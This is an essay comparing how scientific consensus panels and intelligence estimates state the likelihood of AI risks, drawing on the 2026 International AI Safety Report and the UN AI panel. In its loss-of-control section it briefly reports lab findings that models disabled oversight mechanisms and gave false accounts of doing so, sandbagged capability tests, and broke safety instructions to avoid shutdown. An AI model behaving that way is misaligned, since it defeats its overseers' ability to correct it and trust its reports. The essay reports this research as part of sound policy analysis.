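# Scientific caution and intelligence-style judgment in official assessments of AI risk

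## Consensus reports, intelligence estimates and warnings

Governments can ask scientific panels or intelligence services how dangerous artificial intelligence could become. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park and draws on experts from many countries. The United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. Intelligence analysts have spent decades telling ministers and generals what a rival will probably do, based on very incomplete evidence. AI panels report what the research supports and mostly avoid putting a probability on a catastrophe, whereas intelligence analysts have to give a probability, at least in words that official tables define as percentage ranges.

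Which habit serves a government better depends on what it wanted from the document in the first place.

A consensus assessment is a report in which a panel reviews existing research and publishes what its members can jointly support. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments commission these reports, and scientists write them over several years. The coming report on cities is typical. The 195 member governments agreed on an outline in Sofia in the summer of 2024, and scientists then took over the drafting. The IPCC (2025) announced a meeting in Mombasa of nearly 100 authors from more than 50 countries to work on the text, which is due in March 2027. Its readers include ministries and climate negotiators who often distrust one another, and they want an account of the science that their counterparts cannot easily dismiss.

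An intelligence estimate is an official judgment on an uncertain question, made for a decision-maker, with stated likelihood and confidence. In the United States the most authoritative kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. Senior officials, commanders or leaders of Congress usually request one, though the council that manages the drafting sometimes starts one itself. The people who request estimates have a policy to make, and they want to know what is likely, by when, and how far to trust the answer. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, released the main judgments of an estimate on whether Iran was building a nuclear weapon. ODNI's *Iran* (2007) says that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon some time between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence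 bureau thought 2013 was the earliest likely date, and the estimate includes that disagreement next to the main judgment.

A warning is a judgment that a serious harm may be coming, addressed to someone who can act, while there is still time. The model case in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* is the warning that American and British intelligence services gave their governments three months before Russia attacked Ukraine. In the week before the invasion, the UK's Defence Intelligence published Putin's plan on Twitter. Warnings are often given without being commissioned. The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, expects a product to answer a customer's stated need, but PHIA (2025) allows for assessments that nobody asked for, "especially in the realm of early warning".

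In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) draws on decades of writing and consultations with practitioners to identify what warnings have in common. Proctor, an intelligence officer with the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, holds that a warning must be explicit, meaning that the recipient understands that it is a warning and knows who is giving it. It should go to the office with the authority to act, directly or through a trusted adviser, and the sender should find out whether it prompted a decision. In his view, many supposed warnings fail this test because an analyst puts the alarming point on a slide or in a routine report and hopes that somebody notices. He does allow for warnings broadcast to many readers at once.

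Proctor also wants warnings to persuade. This is mostly compatible with the rule that analysts must not push a policy, because Proctor's warner argues that the threat is real and that a decision is due, but leaves the choice of response to the official. When a threat has only one obvious remedy, however, arguing that a decision is due can amount to recommending that remedy.

In *Strategic Warning*, the CIA analyst Jack Davis separates tactical warning, which aims to detect and block a specific incident, from strategic warning, which covers dangers in broader terms so that officials can decide how to prepare. Proctor would drop both terms, partly because agencies use them to claim or avoid work, and partly because the right lead time varies so much by threat. An army massing on a border may allow months. Emerging technologies may call for decisions on research and budgets years ahead, so an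 accurate warning about AI could still come too late to inform those decisions.

Assessments and estimates are types of document, while warning is an act. Writers can use either type to warn readers, but many assessments and estimates contain no warning.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is judged to be, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgment is. Newspapers and officials often confuse the two.

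Analysts can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, meaning they think their grounds for saying so are solid. Someone who holds one of a thousand raffle tickets has a tiny chance of winning and, having counted the tickets, can be very confident of that figure. In the 2007 estimate, ODNI judged with high confidence that Iran would not be technically able to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015.

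The same document also contains the reverse case. Its analysts assessed, with low confidence, that Iran "probably has imported at least some weapons-usable fissile material". "Probably" meant a greater than even chance. The estimate defined "low confidence" as meaning that the information was questionable or too fragmentary to support solid inferences, or that the analysts had serious concerns about the sources.

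For years the CIA declined to conclude whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from nature. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, its director, William Burns, asked analysts for a clear determination, according to an official quoted in KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. In January 2025 the agency announced that it judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. CBS News reported that the change was not based on new intelligence. The agency reached a conclusion because it was asked for one, not because the evidence had changed. This can be read as analysts finally doing their job or as analysts being pressured to produce a headline.

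Confidence levels and probability words convey different information, even though they are related. Some readers doubt this distinction, and the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) objected that the two are not really independent. The objection is partly right, since an analyst with almost no information should not state a probability of 95%. But a fair coin and a boxing match between strangers might both get a forecast of 50%. The two forecasts are equivalent for a bet placed now, yet an hour spent reading about the boxers would shift the second, whereas no amount of reading would shift the first. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses confidence in roughly this sense, to cover the "soundness and stability" of a judgment's foundations and so how easily the judgment might change. A decision-maker who hears "low confidence" learns that the probability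 may well change, and that gathering more evidence could be worthwhile if there is time to wait for it.

The IPCC once defined confidence as a probability. An older IPCC table, reproduced in the National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010), defined "high confidence" as about 8 chances in 10 of being correct. In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) replaced the odds with five verbal levels, from "very low" to "very high", and told authors not to read confidence as a probability.

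### Three official scales

A probability scale is an official table that ties words such as "unlikely" to percentage ranges. The IPCC's scale comes from its 2010 guidance note. The American scale is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). The British scale is PHIA's "probability yardstick". Each has seven main steps, so they can be compared side by side.

| IPCC (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | United States (ODNI) | United Kingdom (PHIA) |
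|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% |
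| Likely: 66–100% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% |

The same word can mean different odds on different scales. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the British and American scales but only "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so "unlikely" covers anything from zero to one in three, including everything "very unlikely", whereas the national scales divide the range into separate steps. The British yardstick leaves gaps between steps, such as the one from 5% to 10%. Its figures are deliberately approximate, and PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative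 data.

"Realistic possibility" is the term outsiders are most likely to misread. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stood still. In ordinary English, the phrase sounds as if it means only that something can't be ruled out, but on the yardstick it means a little under an even chance.

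Words that are not on the scales also need care. In the Iran estimate, "may" and "might" could signal that the analysts could not assess the likelihood, while "we cannot rule out" referred to an improbable event with consequences grave enough to mention. These conventions help only readers who have seen them defined. Without definitions, "AI could cause a catastrophe" might mean that the likelihood is unknown, that it is low but the consequences would be grave, or that it is 40%.

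As the table shows, "IPCC-style caution" allows numerical estimates. The IPCC publishes probabilities, which its authors may base on structured surveys of expert opinion as well as on statistics. Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to report on the tails, the improbable outcomes at the far ends of a range, because a rare event can do enormous or irreversible damage. They remind authors that a finding can be framed to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that either choice has drawbacks.

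The IPCC's 2010 guidance is cautious about when authors may use the likelihood scale. They assign a likelihood to findings in which they have high or very high confidence, and below that level they normally state only their confidence. Where scientists understand the process poorly or cannot measure it, authors do not assign even a confidence level, and instead describe how much evidence there is and how far it agrees. With thin sources, an intelligence analyst can write "probably" and add the label "low confidence", while an IPCC author would as a rule give no probability.

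In both systems, practice does not always match the written rules. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion, and the CIA's one-sentence verdict on Covid-19 appears to conflict with that rule. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, records criticism that IPCC authors applied the 2010 framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Confidence terms have become markedly more common in IPCC reports, and this trend continued in those three.

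### Checking a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, about 20 should occur. A single outcome is little evidence for or against a forecast. If a danger rated at 20% occurs, the rating was not necessarily wrong.

The usual way to grade a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If an analyst gives five separate dangers a 20% chance each and one of them happens, the four that do not happen each have a gap of 0.2, which squares to 0.04. The one that does has a gap of 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The squares add up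 to 0.80, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.16.

A colleague who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25. One who dismissed all five dangers at 0% would score 0.20, because one complete miss adds so much to the score. A third who had put 60% on the danger that struck and 10% on each of the others would score 0.04, far better than the first analyst, whose 20% forecasts were well calibrated but did not distinguish between the five dangers. A good forecaster needs both to be well calibrated and to distinguish likely dangers from unlikely ones.

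This arithmetic cannot be applied to a judgment expressed only as "may". That is one reason PHIA wants every judgment to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that someone can check it later. A panel that publishes only what studies have found can also be corrected if it misread them, but it makes no forecasts that anyone could score.

### What a probability is for

Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for 10 (in millions of any currency), and a flood without the barrier would cost 100. Assume that the barrier works perfectly. If the chance of a flood is 5%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 5, and the barrier is a poor buy. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 20, and the town should build. Acting pays when probability times loss exceeds the cost of acting:

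*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

Here the threshold is 10 / 100, or 10%. If the barrier would prevent only half the damage, the town would pay 10 to save 50, and the threshold would rise to 20%.

So the town needs to know only whether the chance of a flood is above or below 10%, not whether a flood is likely. A British analyst's "highly unlikely" justifies building, because that band starts at about 10%. An American analyst's "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so it doesn't settle the question, and neither does the IPCC's "unlikely". If the possible loss is 1,000, the threshold drops to 1%, and even an American analyst's "almost no chance" justifies building.

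This is the best argument for Proctor's advice that people who warn should think about what is possible as well as what is probable. Most analysis focuses on the most likely outcome, which is the wrong focus when the possible loss is large enough. The advice has a limit, because countless disasters are possible and no government can pay to prevent them all. A scenario describes a possible future and what could be lost in it, but it usually gives no probability, so the reader has to guess *p*.

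Waiting would often improve the guess, but it also uses up the time in which acting still helps. Proctor cautions officials that they can lose the chance to react if they hold out for an unambiguous warning. The AI panels call their version of this problem the evidence dilemma, in which a government must either decide before the evidence exists or wait until it may be too late.

The arithmetic requires a usable estimate of *p*, and for the worst dangers of AI it is disputed whether anyone can supply one. It does explain why critics want more from the panels than a careful summary. Some of them borrow the phrase "scientific reticence" from the climate scientist James Hansen, who used it in 2007 to describe scientists' reluctance to state a serious danger before the evidence is firm. If the charge is fair, the cause may be the way governments built these panels, with many members who must agree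 on a text. Or the panels may be free to give likelihoods, as the IPCC is, and choose not to. The charge may also be wrong, and the panels may have been warning all along.

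## How the international AI reports express uncertainty

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The UN panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), on 1 July. Both reports discuss the future at length, but they mostly describe how good the evidence for a danger is, which is roughly what intelligence analysts mean by confidence. They very rarely say how likely the danger is.

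### Who wrote the reports and who agreed to them

More than 30 people wrote the Safety Report under Yoshua Bengio, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft. The published list of nominators includes China and the European Union but not the United States. Civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed the text.

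None of these reviewers had a veto. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers, who had "full discretion" over the content, adopted the comments they thought appropriate. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any writer or adviser, of the governments that supported it, or even of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Because nobody had to approve individual sentences, the Safety Report is a looser kind of consensus assessment than its list of countries suggests.

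The UN panel comes closer to collective authorship. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacities and also had full discretion over their text, which governments did not have to approve. In the disclaimer, they call the text a "broad consensus", say that no member has to endorse every point, and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Both groups leave out policy recommendations.

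The groups behind the two documents overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of its members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were also senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the documents is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

### Cut-off dates

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, about two months before their report came out. The UN panel gives no cutoff date and says it used the best evidence available "at the time of publication". It promises updates and short thematic briefs during the year, and a first comprehensive report in 2027.

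AI capabilities can change a lot in two months. The research organisation METR measures the longest software task an AI system can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In the Safety Report, which appeared in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best systems at just over two hours. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, gives 12 hours for that same month. METR revised its test tasks in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of a fivefold gap.

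The cut-off date for evidence matters most for unqualified statements about the present. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control permanently. This judgment is firmer than anything they write about the coming years, and it rests on research published by the end of November 2025. Intelligence estimates also go out of date, but officials can request new ones.

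### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the phrase "evidence dilemma", but they describe it a little differently. Bengio and colleagues say that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The United Nations panel describes only the risk of waiting, saying that policymakers need evidence, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Because it leaves out the risk of acting too early, the UN panel's version leans towards acting, even though it makes no recommendation.

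The dilemma also shaped the scope of the Safety Report. The first edition, published in January 2025, included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it means the report now concentrates on the risks with the least published research, even though its method depends on such research.

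Governments that wait for more evidence may not gain much in some cases, because part of that evidence will never be public. Researchers who want to know whether AI helps a beginner make a biological weapon would ideally give some volunteers an AI system and others only the internet, then compare their progress. Bengio and colleagues explain that such a study could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, and that publishing its results could itself be dangerous. Researchers therefore test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and governments classify much of the remaining data.

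According to the executive summary, governments asked for the Safety Report because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". But the chapter on risks opens by cautioning that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action", so ministers who want to act in proportion to likelihood need to find estimates of it elsewhere.

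### "May", "if" and "cannot guarantee"

The UN panel writes in its executive summary that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples are beginners who use AI for fraud, cyber attacks or biotechnology, and highly autonomous systems that nobody has a reliable way to keep under control. This is very hard to use as a forecast. British analysts would have to add a probability term and a timeframe. The American estimate on Iran at least defined "may", but the panel's opening pages give no scale for such words.

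Projections that assume a trend will continue look more precise. The UN panel reports a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. "If this rate of improvement continues", the panel writes, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues similarly project from a seven-month doubling time that systems will progress from tasks of about 30 minutes, which the best now complete 80% of the time, to tasks lasting several days by 2030.

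The arithmetic behind such projections is short. If a task length *L*₀ doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*L* = *L*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Starting from 30 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about 58 hours after 48 months, a little over seven working days. A four-month doubling time gives about 2,050 hours, roughly a working year. Both rates fall inside the UN panel's range, so "if this rate continues" leaves open both whether the trend will hold and which rate the reader should use. On the first question, Bengio and colleagues give reasons for caution. An 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses, and the test tasks lack the resource limits, missing information and coordination problems of real projects. However, they give no probability that the trend will hold.

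The UN panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, went further in the United Nations (2026) press release for the launch, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm".

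The lack of a guarantee matters because, as Bengio and colleagues note, systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, and computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An engineer would not be allowed to install an aircraft part without such a figure. On its own, the lack of a guarantee means only that the probability is above zero, which is also true of a bridge collapsing.

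The phrase "could not rule out" has the same ambiguity. In the Iran estimate, it marked an improbable event. In 2025, several AI companies reported that they could not rule out that new models would help novices build biological weapons. They meant that their tests had not settled the question, not that such help was improbable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections on that basis, and OpenAI called its own measures for two products a "precautionary approach". The companies acted on inconclusive results because they had published rules in advance about what they would do. A government that receives the same finding but has no such rule must decide for itself how much doubt justifies action.

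### Gaps, and the case of lost control

Each of the eight sections on risk in the Safety Report has a passage headed "Evidence gaps", and the UN panel sets out its gaps near the end of its report. Stating a gap can be informative. On biological and chemical weapons, the Safety Report states that it is unclear whether current tests under- or overestimate the risk. On harm from fake content, it states that the statistics are poor partly because embarrassed victims and institutions keep quiet, which suggests that the true numbers are higher than recorded.

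The reports also grade their evidence in ordinary words. They call the evidence "robust" for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, and "early-stage and mixed" for the psychological effects of AI companions. For dangers that depend on future systems, they describe evidence from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. IPCC reports similarly describe the evidence in words where they cannot assign a confidence level, but they use standard terms.

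The discussion of loss of control combines these ways of writing. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They write that the systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity.

The reports describe only early signs of these capabilities. In one laboratory study, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their release. The reports add that most such behaviour fails in basic ways or is detected, and that a real loss of control would require many abilities at once, over long periods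 and outside the laboratory.

They are less sure about the second condition. Misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what people intended, already occurs in small ways, but it is unclear whether those cases foreshadow worse ones. The third condition depends on people's decisions. An AI system that can create new computing resources on a cloud platform has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, and competition may tempt companies to grant such access early.

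Someone used to writing estimates could turn these three conditions into a number by estimating the chance of the first by some year, the chance of the second given the first, and the chance of the third given both, then multiplying them. Bengio and colleagues do not do this. They conclude that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain, and that managing it "could require substantial advance preparation". That is close to a warning, since it implies that officials who wait may lose the opportunity to act. But officials still do not learn whether the chance they should prepare for is one in five or one in a thousand.

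### Five probabilities

The Safety Report's chapters on capabilities and risks do contain probabilities of future events. There are five.

| Forecast | Probability | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 | 50% | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI scores 75% on the same problems by 2030 | 50% | The same experts |
| Progress in the next few years packs six years of advances (2018–2024) into two | 20% | AI forecasting experts, median |
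| The same | 8% | Superforecasters |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 18% | Forecasters, apparently the superforecasters |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate prediction, for numerical forecasts of future events. Bengio presents the institute's forecasts and the OECD's scenarios as among the edition's improvements. The last three figures come from a pilot study. The experts' estimate was already 20%, so the estimate that "increased to 18%" must be the superforecasters'. The report also gives a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030, but this estimates a quantity, not the probability of an event.

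All five probabilities concern how fast AI will improve. The chapter on risks, which range from fraud to loss of control, gives no probability of a future harm. The five figures come from outside forecasters, and the writers neither endorse them nor offer their own.

Numerical probabilities can be checked against one another in a way that verbal ones cannot. If superforecasters give a burst of progress an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance once AI beats researchers on month-long projects, then they can give AI at most a 44% chance (8/18) of beating researchers on those projects. With a higher chance, that scenario alone would contribute more than 8%. Group medians do not obey this rule exactly, but a large violation would show that the group had contradicted itself.

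Events can also test these forecasts, which isn't possible with a phrase like "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems scored under 2% on the full set of FrontierMath problems when it came out in 2024, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached about 25%. If a system passes 75% on the undergraduate-level problems well before 2030, that would suggest these experts underestimated the pace of progress, although one outcome can't discredit a 50% forecast.

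The writers also make their own judgments of likelihood. In a table on cyber threats, they judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to one rising trend, because the work is clearly within its abilities and several sources report real use. They rate its contribution to another trend as only "likely", based on reports of use alone. They give reasons for these judgments, which are about the past, but no percentages. A later chapter lists forecasting, structured rounds of expert questionnaires and probabilistic risk assessment among the tools for managing AI risk, so the writers are familiar with these techniques.

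### Scenarios without odds

The forward-looking part of the Safety Report relies more on scenarios. They come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries. The OECD developed them using expert opinion and its own trial indicators of AI capability. The Safety Report presents all four plausible paths, from stalled to accelerated progress, each with a historical parallel.

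If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 still do some hours-long tasks quickly but remain unreliable and need substantial human help. The parallel is passenger aircraft speeds, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. If progress slows, the systems become useful assistants, much as antibiotic discovery continued at a lower rate after its golden era. If progress continues, they become expert collaborators that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, and the parallel is the steady doubling of computing power on chips. If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work, much as DNA sequencing improved faster than its earlier trend when new methods arrived.

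These four paths cover almost everything that could happen short of AI getting worse. Saying that all of them are plausible therefore cannot turn out wrong, and it does not help anyone choose between a policy for the first and a policy for the fourth. The report says there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. It also says that most experts expect AI to keep improving, which counts against a stall, but it does not rank the paths.

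The scenarios do have one use, which is to correct anyone who had assumed that the probability of AI matching human cognitive ability by 2030 was either zero or 100%. The report treats this outcome as plausible, and because more than 30 governments and organisations helped choose its experts, officials can no longer dismiss the idea as science fiction.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, produced the UK's scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and labelled them "not a statement of policy". The AI Security Institute also supplied part of the secretariat for the Safety Report. Of the five scenarios for 2030, progress slows in two and continues in two. In the fifth, "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. Progress does not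 stall in any of them. By June 2026 the British team evidently thought a stall was not worth presenting to ministers, which is an unstated judgment about likelihood.

The Government Office for Science states that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. For the first set, made in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, the team picked five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which yields 32 combinations. Tests for coherence cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because the scenarios were chosen for variety, the share of them with a given feature doesn't show how likely that feature is. For example, two of the current five have slow progress, but that does not make slow progress 40% likely. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing, because officials are supposed to test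 policies against them.

The office's reason for leaving probabilities out is that, under what it calls uncertainty, even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and collecting more data or "calculating probabilities" cannot resolve that. This is a respectable view, but the office does not apply it consistently. In its key findings it forecasts that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously", and it expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated. Its summary and introduction do not tie "likely" to any percentage, although the British government already has the yardstick, and the National Cyber Security Centre was using it to give "likely" a fixed meaning in judgments about AI a year earlier.

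In the strongest sentence of the British findings, the office writes that without government intervention, AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms", but it uses no word for how likely those harms are.

### Disagreement in print

In the Safety Report's chapters on capabilities and risks, Bengio and colleagues record disputes among experts on more than ten questions, including whether the growth in computing power and data can continue, whether researchers can predict sudden new abilities, and whether AI mainly helps skilled attackers or beginners to make weapons. The common charge that panels of this kind publish only what everyone accepts therefore does not fit the report.

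Many of these passages explain why experts disagree. Economists who expect modest effects on jobs and economists who expect falling wages and employment differ partly because they assume different things about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A labour ministry could watch for evidence on both questions. On loss of control, six of the cited works are by people who think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four are by people who do not. The sceptics argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

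Readers can't tell how widely each view is held. "Some experts" could be a handful or half the field, and six citations against four are little evidence either way. The writers put numbers on a disagreement only in the pilot study of faster progress, with the 20% and 8% in the table above. Readers of the Iran estimate could compare its main judgment directly with a named office's own date, whereas the disputes in the Safety Report are between cited authors. The report's contributors "differ on some points", but the introduction does not specify who differs or on what.

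The United Nations panel has a mandate to document "consensus and disagreements", but its executive summary, which is as far as many ministers will read, records no disputes between scientists. The panel's members write there that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous AI are lacking, without mentioning the experts who think a loss of control is implausible. The summary of the Safety Report includes at least one open dispute, among economists. Bengio chaired both reports, but a minister who reads only the summaries will find the danger more settled in the UN version, which came out five months later.

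## The case for keeping to what the evidence settles

The AI panels are cautious by choice. Maria Ressa told reporters that the UN panel had deliberately chosen a cautious approach, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She and Yoshua Bengio gave some of the reasons for this caution at a press briefing on 1 July 2026, the day the panel published its report. The other reasons come from climate scientists, who have argued about the same kind of caution for 25 years.

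### Facts and preferences

Bengio's main reason was that facts and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep the science separate from the policy. Speech-recognition software produced the United Nations transcript of the briefing, so the transcript is more reliable for the substance of his remarks than for their wording.

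The wrangling he meant happens because governments approve IPCC summaries line by line. At a session in Berlin in April 2014, delegations removed graphs that sorted emissions by countries' income, a grouping that mattered in the climate talks then under way. The graphs stayed in the full report, which governments do not edit line by line.

The UN panel avoids this because governments do not approve its text. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why its members had not called for an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and undermine its ability to supply evidence. A separate UN forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, handles recommendations and was due to open in Geneva the following week. Ressa argued that making no recommendations also makes the report more useful, because officials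 in Washington, Beijing and Manila can all work from it.

Groups with quite different politics had asked for something similar. While governments were still negotiating the panel's mandate, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, proposed in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) that the panel's work be objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden. The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, made a similar request in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, although it would have let the panel set out policy options for governments to consider.

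A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science, and that this had not worked. Many of its experts had ended up telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the panel is one part of a larger process, and that scientists can argue for policies outside it, as he and Ressa both do.

That is a reasonable division of labour, but it is hard to maintain in public. Earlier in the same briefing, Bengio had described a future in which AI speeds up AI research, and said his role was to warn that this could happen and that societies were not ready. Ressa described the panel's strongest "directional" claim as the need to regulate the machinery of online persuasion instead of individual posts, which is very close to a recommendation. The National told its readers that the report "urged governments to strengthen international co-operation", and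 readers will find prescriptions in a text like this whether or not its writers intended any.

The more serious difficulty is that the argument does not justify all of the panels' practice. A preference is a view about what people should want or do. The chance that AI will help someone build a biological weapon by 2030 is hard to estimate, but it is a claim about the world, so it falls on the factual side of Bengio's line. In the case of the flood barrier, scientists could estimate the chance of a flood and leave the town to decide what it was willing to pay. Intelligence analysts also have to stay out of policy, but they still use the word "likely" in their assessments.

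Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists cannot keep values out of their work, because how much evidence they should require before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists can state a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and leave the choice to whoever has to live with the consequences. If Jeffrey is right, a panel that wants to keep preferences out has a reason to publish probabilities, since calling a question "not settled" already depends on a judgment about how much error is tolerable. Rudner had foreseen this answer, and pointed out that a scientist who states a probability is accepting that the figure is good enough to state. Neither practice is free of values, but a probability at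 least lets a reader with different values draw a different conclusion.

The principle of keeping scientific assessment separate from policymaking is a good reason for AI panels not to recommend policies, and it applies to AI nearly as well as to climate. It is a much weaker reason not to estimate how likely the risks are, unless the estimates would have so little basis that they reflected the temperament of the people making them.

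### An account that rivals can share

In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues ask whether IPCC authors should use AI tools to search the literature and draft their reports. They argue that a core function of the IPCC is to produce an account that has scientific authority and that governments also regard as politically legitimate. Its last full assessment took more than 700 selected authors and ran to about 8,000 pages. Software might eventually do much of this work faster if the aim were only to summarise research.

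The legitimacy comes from the procedure. Hundreds of researchers from different countries and disciplines reach a common view by arguing with one another, and then governments and a group of the authors agree on the summary. Delegations at the UN climate talks do not usually question the summary after that, so they can spend their time on who should cut emissions and who should pay.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wants to do something like this. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel presents the report as a "common scientific starting point" for the Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members include two each from the United States and China, and one each from Russia, Iran and Israel.

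Keeping to documented findings plausibly helps here. A Chinese official who reads that AI systems in a laboratory have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down can ask Chinese scientists to repeat the experiment. If the panel wrote instead that the chance of a catastrophe was 10%, the official could not check the figure in the same way, and might suspect that it served a competitor who wanted China to slow down. An intelligence service does not have this problem, because it writes for one government, which already knows that its analysts are on its side.

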